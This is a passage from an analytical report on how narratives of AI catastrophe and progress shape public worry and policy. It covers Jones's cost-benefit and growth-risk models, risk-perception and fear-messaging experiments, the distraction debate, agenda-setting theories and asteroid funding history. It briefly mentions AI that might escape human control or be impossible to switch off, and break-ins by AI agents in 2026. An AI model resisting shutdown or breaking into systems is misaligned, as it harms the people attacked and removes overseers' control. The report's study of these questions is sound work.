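The foundation has also avoided a single ranking. It kept global health and catastrophic risks as separate portfolios, so it could fund malaria nets without showing that they do more good per dollar than AI research. Its staff call this worldview diversification, which means giving substantial sums to causes that look best under different moral and factual assumptions. In effect, the foundation concedes that the three factors can't settle the choice.

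### Cost-benefit analysis

Governments more often compare policies in monetary terms. An analyst lists a policy's effects, puts a price on each, multiplies uncertain effects by their probability, reduces the value of later ones, and compares the total with the policy's cost. In principle, the total includes even a one-in-a-million disaster, weighted by its probability. In practice, analysts often leave out effects that have no probability estimate.

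Analysts use a discount rate to give later effects less weight, and part of that rate can reflect the chance of catastrophe. In the 2022 edition of the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for British officials, the standard rate is 3.5% a year. One percentage point of that is for catastrophic risk, the chance that some devastating event wipes out a project's benefits. The 2014 investigation describes a similar step in the Stern Review of climate economics, which the British government published in 2006. The review assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction each year and so counted future benefits for slightly less. In both cases, the possibility of disaster lowers the calculated value of protecting the future, and analysts treat that possibility as fixed instead of something a policy could change.

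At the Green Book's standard discount rates, which fall over time, £1 million of benefit in a hundred years is worth about £50,000 today. Health benefits are discounted more slowly. Discounting works strongly against any project whose benefit is a safer next century.

Cost-benefit analysis can strongly favour prevention when the danger could come within twenty years. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that American policymakers place on a life. Economists get such figures from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 workers would each give up $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US output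 per head. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending 5% of GDP each year, depending on how well the spending works.

In an earlier draft, Jones calculates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity in response to covid, which posed a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. In most scenarios of his full model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. In the United States that would be around $300 billion a year, far more than anyone spends now.

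Covid is a weaker precedent than it seems, because people stayed at home when a virus was already killing their neighbours, and nobody voted in advance to give up 4% of GDP. The dollar value of a life is also estimated from what people pay to avoid small risks, and a person can't pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk as easily as $100 to avoid a tiny one.

Even with the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100, the same arithmetic justifies spending $38,000 a person, or about $500 a year until the end of the century. That is still over half a percent of US output per head, and it counts only people now alive. But the calculation assumes that the money removes the whole risk. If it removes a hundredth, the justified sum is a hundred times smaller, and there is no good evidence yet on which assumption is closer to the truth.

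### Growth and extinction in one equation

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of human extinction people should accept from AI that could make them much richer. The paper puts the gain that progress narratives emphasize and the loss that catastrophe narratives emphasize into one equation.

In the simplest version, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it brings a 1% chance of human extinction. People can stop whenever they like, keep what they have gained and face no further risk from AI. They choose how many years, *T*, to run it, so as to make the following as large as possible:

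(chance of surviving *T* years) × (utility of the consumption reached after *T* years)

In Jones's model, another year of AI raises consumption by the growth rate *g* and carries an existential risk *δ*. People should continue while *g/δ* is greater than *v*, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones takes *v* to be about 6 today, so with 10% growth and a 1% risk, *g/δ* is 10 and starting is worthwhile. As people get richer, *v* rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

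How quickly *v* rises depends on the curvature of utility, often written *γ*, which describes how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When *γ* is 1, utility is logarithmic and each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. When *γ* is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last and wellbeing has a ceiling, so beyond some point more wealth is hardly worth risking a life for.

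| Curvature (*γ*) | Years people would run AI | Rise in consumption | Extinction risk they would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2.4% |

In an account published by the Stanford institute SIEPR, Jones says he was surprised that people with logarithmic preferences would take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. That result has them using AI for forty years and assumes a yearly risk of 1%, a number nobody has measured. If the risk is 2% instead, *g/δ* drops to 5, below the threshold of 6, and the same people should never start.

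Estimates of curvature vary, but many are above 1, which favours caution. The same pattern holds in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), where extinction risk builds up as consumption grows instead of staying constant. A planner accepts very little risk when curvature is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth, but accepts much more when curvature is 1 or below, by an amount that depends on how much AI speeds up growth.

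Jones found an exception when AI also cures diseases, because the benefit then comes in years of life, which do not lose their value as people get richer. Large cuts in ordinary mortality could then make a substantial extinction risk worth taking, even at high curvature. This is the most defensible version of Andreessen's claim that delay kills people. It is strongest if only people alive now count, because they will all die eventually without such cures, whereas future generations would never live if humanity went extinct.

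The assumption that people can stop is hard to accept, because a system dangerous enough to kill everyone may be impossible to switch off, and rival companies and countries may not stop together. People would then face a single gamble they can't leave, and its odds may not be 1% a year. The model also has one planner choosing for everybody, so it can't represent a company that takes most of the profit while the whole world shares the risk. Jones's equation is most useful for showing why people disagree. Two people who accept the same growth rate and the same risk can still reach opposite conclusions because they differ about how much being rich is worth.

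### Whether growth makes people safer

Jones treats the risk as something society accepts in exchange for growth. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the economist Philip Trammell argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that growth can also reduce it. In their model, better technology makes catastrophe easier to cause but also makes people richer, and so more willing to give up consumption for safety. At first the added danger outweighs the added safety, and the yearly risk rises. Later people spend so much on safety that it falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some think air pollution follows it.

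If risk depends on which technologies exist, faster growth shortens the dangerous period. Suppose that period lasts a hundred years and the risk of catastrophe is 0.2% a year. The total chance of catastrophe is then about 18%. If growth doubles and the period lasts only fifty years, the chance falls to about 9.5%. On this reasoning, a long period of stagnation at a dangerous level of technology is one of the worst outcomes, and advocates of slowing down need to explain how the pause would be used.

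High curvature in the utility function made people in Jones's model stop early, but it strengthens the case for faster growth in Aschenbrenner and Trammell's model. When curvature is high, rich people gain little from more consumption, so they are more willing to pay for protection. Aschenbrenner and Trammell can therefore agree with Jones about human preferences and still favour faster growth.

Their result depends on two conditions, and AI may meet neither. The first is that danger comes from having a technology rather than from inventing it. If each invention is itself dangerous, as it might be when a company first switches on a much more capable system, people face the same number of dangerous steps at any speed. Going faster then doesn't reduce the danger, and it leaves less time to learn from one step before the next.

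The second condition is that societies buy the safety they can afford. Rich countries did spend more on clean air and safer cars as they grew, but their own citizens got most of the benefit. They have much less incentive to spend on preventing a global catastrophe, because the benefit would be shared with other countries. If governments buy protection only once frightened citizens demand it, the spending could lag the extra wealth by decades.

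## How people respond to messages of progress and disaster

If governments buy protection only after frightened citizens demand it, their spending depends on what frightens citizens, and the probability of a disaster has little effect on that. The health ministry's choice between laboratories and screening depends on whether the yearly chance of an epidemic is nearer 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, but experiments suggest that most people outside the ministry would react to those two figures in much the same way.

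### How people judge small risks

From the 1970s the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards, from bicycles to nuclear reactors, on a long list of qualities. In *Perception of Risk*, Slovic (1987) describes how the ratings of 81 hazards could be reduced to two main factors, dread and unfamiliarity. A hazard scores high on dread if it seems uncontrollable and fatal, could kill many people at once, and falls on people who get little benefit from it. It scores high on unfamiliarity if it is new, invisible, slow to do its damage and poorly understood by science.

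Nuclear power scored high on both dread and how unknown its risks seemed. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while risk experts ranked it 20th. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted it strictly regulated. *Credible Threat*, a 2020 study of how people saw the coronavirus and climate change, found a similar split, with threat and dread in one group and feeling informed about a risk and believing that science understands it in the other.

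The experts in Slovic's surveys mostly ranked hazards by how many people they kill in a year. That measure leaves out disasters that haven't happened yet. The public's dread at least reflects how many people could die at once, so the public wasn't simply wrong to see the risks differently.

People also judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Sunstein (2002) illustrates this with insurance in *Probability Neglect*. After an earthquake, the share of people with earthquake insurance jumps, then drops steadily as memories fade. People on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. People have no memories of an unprecedented disaster, so they have to take their examples from films.

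Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, focuses mainly on a different error, which he calls probability neglect. When an outcome arouses strong feelings, people concentrate on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. He describes an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which people said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median answer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%, which is about what an economist would expect. Other participants imagined a painful but harmless electric shock instead, and their medians were $7 and $10, an increase of less than half for a 99-fold increase in probability.

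People can neglect differences between small probabilities even without strong feelings. For *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman told people the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant. Sunstein reports that people would pay the same average amount for insurance whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. Each person saw only one figure and had nothing to compare it with. Kunreuther and his co-authors concluded that people need fairly rich context to tell small probabilities apart, such as comparisons with car accidents and other familiar risks that are more or less likely.

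Averages like these can also hide two opposite reactions. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss. Average bids were close to the expected loss until the probability fell to 1%, when some people bid nothing and others bid much more than the insurance was worth. The split persisted when the experimenters raised the loss to $40, which made the expected loss 40 cents, and let people play 50 rounds.

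Technology risks usually come without an agreed probability, which seems to make people even less sensitive to the odds. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (2012) describes an insurance experiment with large sums at stake, in which some people learned the exact chance of a loss and others got only a vague idea of it. With vague odds, fewer people refused to pay anything, and those who did pay offered more. People's worry predicted their offers much better than their own probability estimates did. Raising the vague probability a thousandfold barely changed the offers.

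Sunstein comes close to saying that numbers are useless to campaigners and that only vivid stories work. If a government wants people to take a real danger seriously, he advises it to describe the worst case and leave out the statistics. To calm people about a tiny risk, he suggests changing the subject, because discussing an unlikely danger tends to make people more worried about it, even when most of what they hear is reassuring. If that holds for AI, Pinker's essays on why doom is unlikely may have worried some of his readers.

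Institutions have less excuse than individuals for neglecting probability. One person can sensibly ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but if 200 million people face it, a regulator should expect it to harm 400 of them. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* argues that companies and governments overreact to unlikely dangers much as individuals do, partly because they have to respond to individuals. But Sunstein allows that concentrating on the worst case may be reasonable when nobody can assign a probability to an event. This exception matters for AI because a person who is told that the chance of catastrophe lies somewhere between 0.1% and 25% has no agreed probability to take into account.

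The period a speaker chooses also affects how a small risk sounds. Sunstein mentions a study in which 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt if the chance of being killed was 0.00000025 per trip. Someone who makes 40,000 trips in a lifetime would have a 1% chance of dying that way. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, see promise in stating flood risk over many years, but leave open whether the effect lasts. Writers on catastrophe already state risks over long periods. Toby Ord's one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the next century equals about 1 in 550 a year, if the risk is constant. Both versions are honest, but they give readers very different impressions.

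### Fear, hope and what people do next

Experiments can test Pinker's complaint that talk of doom makes people give up, and researchers have run them mostly in health. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The studies compared people who saw frightening messages about dangers such as smoking or unsafe sex with people who saw no message or a less frightening one. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. At that effect size, a randomly chosen person who saw a frightening message would be further in that direction than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 58% of the time, against 50% if the message had no effect.

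Tannenbaum and colleagues found no group or circumstance in which frightening messages reliably backfired. The messages had about twice the effect when they also told people that they could do something effective about the danger. They had a larger effect on things people do once, such as getting screened, than on habits people have to keep up.

For *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (2016), the Australian psychologists Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding gave people different accounts of global carbon emissions. People who read an optimistic account of progress in bringing emissions under control were less motivated to act on climate change than those who read a pessimistic one. They also saw climate change as less of a risk and felt less distress. Motivation was strongly related to distress but only weakly to hope. This complicates the case for using progress narratives to encourage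 effort, as Max Roser does. His charts differ from the emissions account, however, because he attributes most of the improvement they show to people's work and pairs them with reminders of how bad things still are.

Fear and hope both look less powerful in the largest experiment on climate messages. Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a deliberately gloomy account of the consequences of climate change. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policy, willingness to share information on social media, and how long people kept at a tedious task to get real trees planted.

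The gloomy account raised information sharing by about 12%, more than any other intervention. None of the eleven interventions increased tree planting, and several, including the gloomy account, reduced it. The largest gain in policy support was only 2.6%, from writing a letter to someone in a future generation, and the largest gain in belief was 2.3%.

The tree-planting result gives Pinker some support, since people who had read the gloomy account were less willing to do boring work to get trees planted. The 248 health samples mostly contradict him. Some messages probably do make some people fatalistic, but alarm doesn't usually have that effect. Anyone who claims that a message works should say which behavior it changes, because the same few minutes of reading can make people post more but do less to get trees planted.

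These effect sizes shouldn't be applied directly to engineered pandemics or AI. A smoker who hears a warning can stop smoking and gets most of the benefit. Someone frightened by a warning about AI can sign a petition or write to a legislator, but will probably never find out whether it helped. If the health results apply at all, warnings about AI that offer nothing useful to do should have effects at the weak end of the range. Climate change is a closer match because the remedy is collective. But most people in the 63 countries had heard about climate change for years and had already made up their minds, whereas opinions about a newer technology may be easier to change. Two findings seem most likely to transfer: efficacy matters, and sharing a warning is a poor predictor of acting on it.

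### Whether extinction warnings hide present harms

Critics who focus on present harms worry less about fatalism than about distraction. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made this case in Scientific American in 2023, and others still make it. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that when protest centres on a hypothetical system that might escape human control, people neglect questions about who owns data, who holds power and who gets the economic gains.

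Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the main test of this. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments from the first half of 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. They registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

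Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines about AI and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that only the content would differ. Participants in three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential threats, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

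Warnings about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the second increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. Participants generally rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, and thought the two would matter about equally if they happened.

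In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction. In the third experiment the same rating was 0.11 points higher, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Judging by the published figures, the third experiment rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points. Participants in the second experiment rated one randomly chosen statement about present harms, while those in the third rated all of them. The headlines may have had a small distraction effect on this one measure, but it would be far smaller than the crowding-out that critics describe.

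The experiments have two larger limits. First, participants read five headlines once, which is very little compared with years of news coverage, and answered straight afterwards, so a slow shift in what people care about wouldn't show up. Second, they were paid volunteers from a survey website, balanced by gender and ideology but not a random sample of either country. Hoes and Gilardi repeated parts of their own work, but independent replication is overdue. A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, still relies on their experiments to assess the claim about individuals.

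Arvind Narayanan, who argues against using extinction forecasts in policy, has said publicly that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He separates a claim about individual opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi tested, from a claim about the advocacy groups that influence policy. He thinks events have not supported the second claim either, and cites President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which gave something to both people worried about safety and people worried about bias.

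Some people suggest that talk of extinction drove investment in AI, because the two grew together. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT made people interested in AI, investors followed, and the speed of development then made more people worry about extinction.

### The finite pool of worry

The distraction argument is a special case of an older idea in psychology, that people can only worry so much, so a new fear pushes out an old one. The psychologist Elke Weber has done much to spread this idea, known as the "finite pool of worry". Weber (2006) warned in *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk* that people who raise concern about global warming should take care not to lower concern about other important risks. In Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*, she attributes dips in American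 concern about climate change to the terrorist attacks of 2001 and the financial collapse of 2008.

Grist (2010) describes two early studies. In one, farmers in Argentina rated how much they worried about politics, the economy and the weather, then saw a worrying climate forecast. They became more worried about the weather and less worried about politics, though nothing in politics had changed. In the other, when unemployment rose in a California county, fewer people there named the environment as the most important policy issue.

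The Californian result looks like the same effect but could occur without it. People can name only one issue as the most important. If a newly laid-off worker switches from "the environment" to "jobs", the environment's share falls even if that worker is as worried about the environment as before.

The covid pandemic provided a better test because it gave almost everybody a serious new worry at once. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, found that attention to climate change fell as attention to covid rose, but worry about climate change did not fall. An early poster on the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), reported the same pattern for terrorism. The researchers concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for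 a finite pool of worry is limited.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, just after the first wave of covid deaths. The respondents' concern about climate change had hardly fallen, and they called it a bigger threat than covid. However, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of young people's mental health, cites some studies in which worry about climate change did fall during the pandemic or during wars, and calls the evidence mixed.

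Attention can also affect worry. The psychologist Leaf Van Boven and colleagues found that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even briefly, made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing. According to CU Boulder, a risk also seems less dangerous to people who aren't thinking about it. Worry may therefore last through a year or two of inattention but fade over ten, though nobody has tested this for AI.

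The distinction between attention and worry supports the critics more than Hoes and Gilardi's results do. Their complaint is mostly about what gets discussed, and discussion seems to be what runs short. A newspaper with room for one AI story on its front page has to choose between extinction and biased hiring software. But covid and climate change are separate subjects, while extinction and biased software both concern AI. A reader alarmed about one may pay more attention to the other, as the 0.18-point rise in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment suggests. Talk of extinction from AI may therefore be more likely to compete with subjects outside AI, such as malaria or housing, than with AI's present harms.

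### Which warnings make people want to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested which warnings about AI make people want to act, in a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The team wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition in mind.

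Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, which were also the most consistent. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. They did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked them fourth out of six.

All four authors work for organisations with an interest in the answer. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to make the public care about the risks of AI. The others are at Blue State, an agency that runs campaigns for political and charitable clients, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. The Centre presents public mobilisation as the paper's purpose. But the bias doesn't obviously favour the main result, because Trippenbach and colleagues count themselves among the people who were moved to act by warnings of mortal danger, and they report that such warnings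 do badly with nearly everyone else.

The researchers conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme" for engaging the public, but their method supports only a narrower conclusion. When people have to choose between messages, one theme must come last, even if all six would persuade them. The study had no comparison group that saw no message, and it did not measure whether anyone signed anything. Three messages are also a small sample of what a good writer could say about extinction.

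Messages about weapons of mass destruction also describe a catastrophe, but they did moderately well, ahead of those about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues think that current security fears helped. So people don't seem to dislike messages about disaster as such, but they respond less to a disaster they can't picture. This fits the availability heuristic and may explain why warnings about nuclear war have sometimes worked so well. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about a nuclear attack, affected people because cities had burned within living memory, while audiences know runaway AI mainly from *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*.

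Their other explanations are weaker. One is that people avoid thinking about death, but public searches for "AI regulation" rose from almost nothing in August 2025, when stories appeared about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested these psychological theories on AI messages.

Jobs have a drawback as a theme for mobilising people. In focus groups, people cared deeply about losing work to AI but rarely connected this with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Even the most compelling of 18 messages can therefore lead people to take a course rather than write to a legislator.

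Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with jobs and children and build support for measures such as safety testing and independent audits, which would also reduce the chance of catastrophe. This is almost the reverse of the distraction argument, because they hope concern about present harms will also lead to action on extinction risk. They admit that this might not happen, and that governments could respond only with age limits on chatbots.

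### Concern, salience and money

The same paper reports that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In Seismic's own survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, however, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Both findings can be true, because people can be concerned about many issues at once but have to place some above others in a ranking.

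Polls that show rising worry about AI, including the national polls taken after the incidents of 2026, don't establish that AI has become an important issue to voters. Better evidence would come from asking people an open question about the country's biggest problem, or from looking at which issues decide their votes.

*Credible Threat* found that people who saw the coronavirus or climate change as more threatening were also more likely to support government spending on research to reduce the risk, even after allowing for their politics. This gives some support to the idea that public fear can lead to spending on prevention, but survey answers are further removed from budget decisions. Respondents who support more research rarely have to say which hospital or road should get less money, as a finance ministry does. The correlation may also arise partly because people who already favour public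 spending on a problem describe it as more threatening to justify their view.

Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when the public pays little attention to an issue, the preferences of elites and the workings of institutions mostly determine policy. They take this as a reason to fear the AI industry's lobbyists, who have money and know which officials to call. But it also means that a warning about extinction can fail with most of the public and still affect policy if it persuades a few ministers and their advisers.

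## How a threat reaches an agenda and leaves it

A campaigner who persuades a minister that a threat is real may still see no action, because ministers already believe in far more problems than they can work on. Political scientists have studied for fifty years how an issue moves from being known to being acted on. Three of their theories are still widely used, and they imply different things about a threat that has never occurred.

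### Downs's issue-attention cycle

In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs described how the public takes up a problem and then drops it. His example was the environment, but he meant the account to be general. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists his five stages, which work roughly like this:

1. The pre-problem state. The condition exists, and may be at its worst, but only experts and campaigners worry about it.
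2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Something dramatic alerts the public, and politicians promise a quick solution.
3. Realizing the costs of significant progress. People learn that a solution would take a lot of money or mean giving up things they like.
4. Gradual decline of public interest. Some people are discouraged, many are bored, and another issue is usually entering its second stage.
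5. The post-problem state. Attention is low, with occasional revivals, but the agencies and laws that politicians created in the second stage carry on.

Downs thought public attention rose and then faded for problems that hurt only a minority at any one time, come from arrangements that benefit most people, and aren't exciting enough to hold an audience. A disaster that a profitable technology might one day cause closely fits the first two conditions, since it hasn't hurt anyone yet and the technology has many customers.

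On Downs's account, a threat like this should stay in the first stage unless a film, an accident or a near miss makes it vivid. Any public alarm should then fade quickly, because no new victims keep the story going. Attention fades quickly even when there are real victims. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named flood protection as one of their two main priorities for rebuilding. Two years later, only 2% of the city's voters called it their top concern. The questions were worded differently, which probably explains part of the drop, but not most of it.

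So campaigners should care a great deal about what governments set up during the short second stage. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* found that American government organisations were most active during the peak of public concern or immediately after it. An agency founded then can work on the problem for decades after voters have forgotten it.

### Kingdon's streams

The American political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people in Washington who worked on health and transport, and in 1984 published a theory that divides policymaking into three mostly separate streams. The problem stream contains the conditions officials think need action. The policy stream contains the solutions specialists have been drafting, often for years and sometimes before anyone has a use for them. The politics stream contains elections, interest groups and the national mood.

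Policy changes when somebody joins the streams during a "policy window", a brief period when officials are ready to act. Kingdon called such people "policy entrepreneurs". A new government or a disaster can open a window.

According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a problem can enter the first stream when officials see an indicator get worse, when they get feedback that an existing programme is failing, or when an event forces them to pay attention to it. A threat that has never occurred has no programme to produce feedback and usually no indicator, so its advocates depend heavily on events.

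Advocates can prepare the policy stream in advance. People who want companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, for example, can write a bill, estimate its cost and find a sponsor, then wait for something else, such as an epidemic of an ordinary virus, to open a window. Kingdon's theory is encouraging for patient specialists, but it is hard to disprove because almost any new law can be described afterwards as three streams coming together.

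### Punctuated equilibrium

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, also American political scientists, developed punctuated equilibrium theory to explain why most policies barely change from year to year while a few change enormously. They took the theory's name from evolutionary biology. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) sets out the mechanism.

A government can't discuss everything at once, so it leaves most issues to small communities of specialists, which handle thousands of them in parallel. Sometimes one group dominates a community and has what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. A policy image, meaning a simple and attractive idea of what the policy is for, supports the monopoly and gives outsiders no reason to interfere. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, adds that insiders protect themselves by presenting an issue as largely solved,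 or as too dull and technical for anyone else. Change is slow because the system damps down pressure, much as a thermostat does, a process Baumgartner and colleagues call negative feedback.

The monopoly breaks when the technology's image changes. Americans once associated civilian nuclear power with economic progress and expertise. Opponents replaced this image with one of danger and environmental damage, and people who had left the subject to engineers felt entitled to a say. Excluded groups can also take their case to a court, a state government or a different committee ("venue shopping"). As more people pay attention, others join in, and this positive feedback can quickly produce a large change. New rules and agencies then keep the change in place.

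Baumgartner and colleagues compare this to a pile of sand, in which a landslide may follow a heavy blow or just one more grain. On this theory, a threat can change policy without having occurred, because a new image and a new venue can be enough. The theory is therefore the most hopeful of the three for people who tell catastrophe narratives, though they can't use it to predict when policy will change.

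In *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017) compared front-page stories in *The New York Times* with hearings in the US Congress from 1996 to 2006. More stories on a subject led to more hearings, as earlier studies had found. But each extra story had a larger effect during a "media storm", a large surge in coverage. Ten stories in one week probably do more for a cause than ten spread over a year. Walgrave and colleagues don't claim that newspapers alone cause the hearings, since coverage partly reflects real events.

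Causes are even harder to identify when several possible ones rise together. Federal spending on crime and justice in the United States doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Just before that, press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings had all jumped together, while crime was rising and many cities had riots. Baumgartner and colleagues say it is impossible to tell which of the three kinds of attention came first. Anyone who credits a single campaign, book or speech with changing spending faces the same difficulty.

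### Focusing events

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely for an event that pushes a problem onto the agenda. Thomas Birkland, who studies disaster policy, gave it a testable definition, which DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, quote. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and the harm falls on a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

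Birkland says "potential" because nobody can know beforehand whether an event will have any effect. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings get enormous attention in the United States but seldom change the law, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research finding that a window rarely opens after a single event and tends to need several similar events over time. They warn that a new law doesn't prove anyone learned anything, since many laws only send more money to existing programmes.

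Covid doesn't fit the definition of a focusing event well, although commentators called it one. It took weeks to spread, experts had expected something like it, and it struck many places. DeLeo and colleagues found that it dominated the agendas of Congress and the national media, but by early 2021 had not yet produced much learning about future epidemics. Officials usually learn of epidemics through rising case counts. They may learn of gradual harms from AI in the same way, although the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were sudden.

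The definition includes events that only reveal a possible harm, so near misses and small examples can be focusing events for a threat that has never materialised. Asteroids have had several such events.

### Asteroids, where the odds are known

Nobody knows the risk from AI or engineered viruses, so nobody can say whether attention followed it, but astronomers can count asteroids. They estimate that an asteroid at least a kilometre wide, large enough to ruin harvests around the world, hits the Earth about once every half a million years or more. One at least 140 metres wide, which could devastate a region, hits roughly once every 20,000 years. These rates didn't change between 1994 and 2025, so any large change in spending must have another explanation.

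| Year | What happened | NASA's yearly budget for asteroid threats (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter | $1 million |
| 1998 | NASA adopted a goal of finding 90% of asteroids over 1 km | $3 million |
| 2005 | Congress extended the goal to asteroids over 140 metres | $4 million |
| 2009 | No major event | $4 million |
| 2012 | NASA was planning to send astronauts to an asteroid | $20 million |
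| 2013 | A meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk | $20 million |
| 2014 | First full budget after Chelyabinsk | $40 million |
| 2019 | NASA was preparing a test of deflection | $150 million |
| 2025 | Alert over asteroid 2024 YR4 | over $250 million, requested before the alert |

In July 1994, astronomers and television audiences watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark scars, some as wide as the Earth. The collision harmed nobody, and astronomers had predicted it more than a year ahead, so it meets only part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. But a proposed response already existed. After an asteroid came within about twice the Moon's distance from Earth in 1989, Congress asked NASA for a study. In 1992 the astronomers who carried it out proposed a network of six new telescopes, which would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run.

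In July 1994, the month comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter, a committee of the House of Representatives voted to have NASA plan a catalogue of large asteroids and comets. NASA adopted the goal in 1998, a year when newspapers briefly reported that an asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028 and Hollywood released two films about impacts. NASA never built the proposed network of new telescopes. Astronomers used existing ones, on a few million dollars a year, and by 2011 they had found over 90% of the large near-Earth asteroids. None of those is due to hit the Earth in the next century.

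The catastrophe narrative appears in the law. In 2005 Congress declared that near-Earth objects pose "a serious and credible threat to humankind", mentioned the extinction of the dinosaurs, and told NASA to find 90% of those over 140 metres by 2020. The search budget stayed at about $4 million. In 2010 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, pointed out that no administration had asked for new money to meet the target and Congress had not provided any.

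Funding for asteroid detection first rose sharply between 2009 and 2012, before the Chelyabinsk meteor. The council's report probably helped, but President Obama also wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid, so NASA needed to find a suitable one. On 15 February 2013 an object about 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk, in the Russian Urals, with the energy of some thirty Hiroshima bombs. Nobody had detected it beforehand. It injured about 1,500 people, mostly with flying glass, and killed no one.

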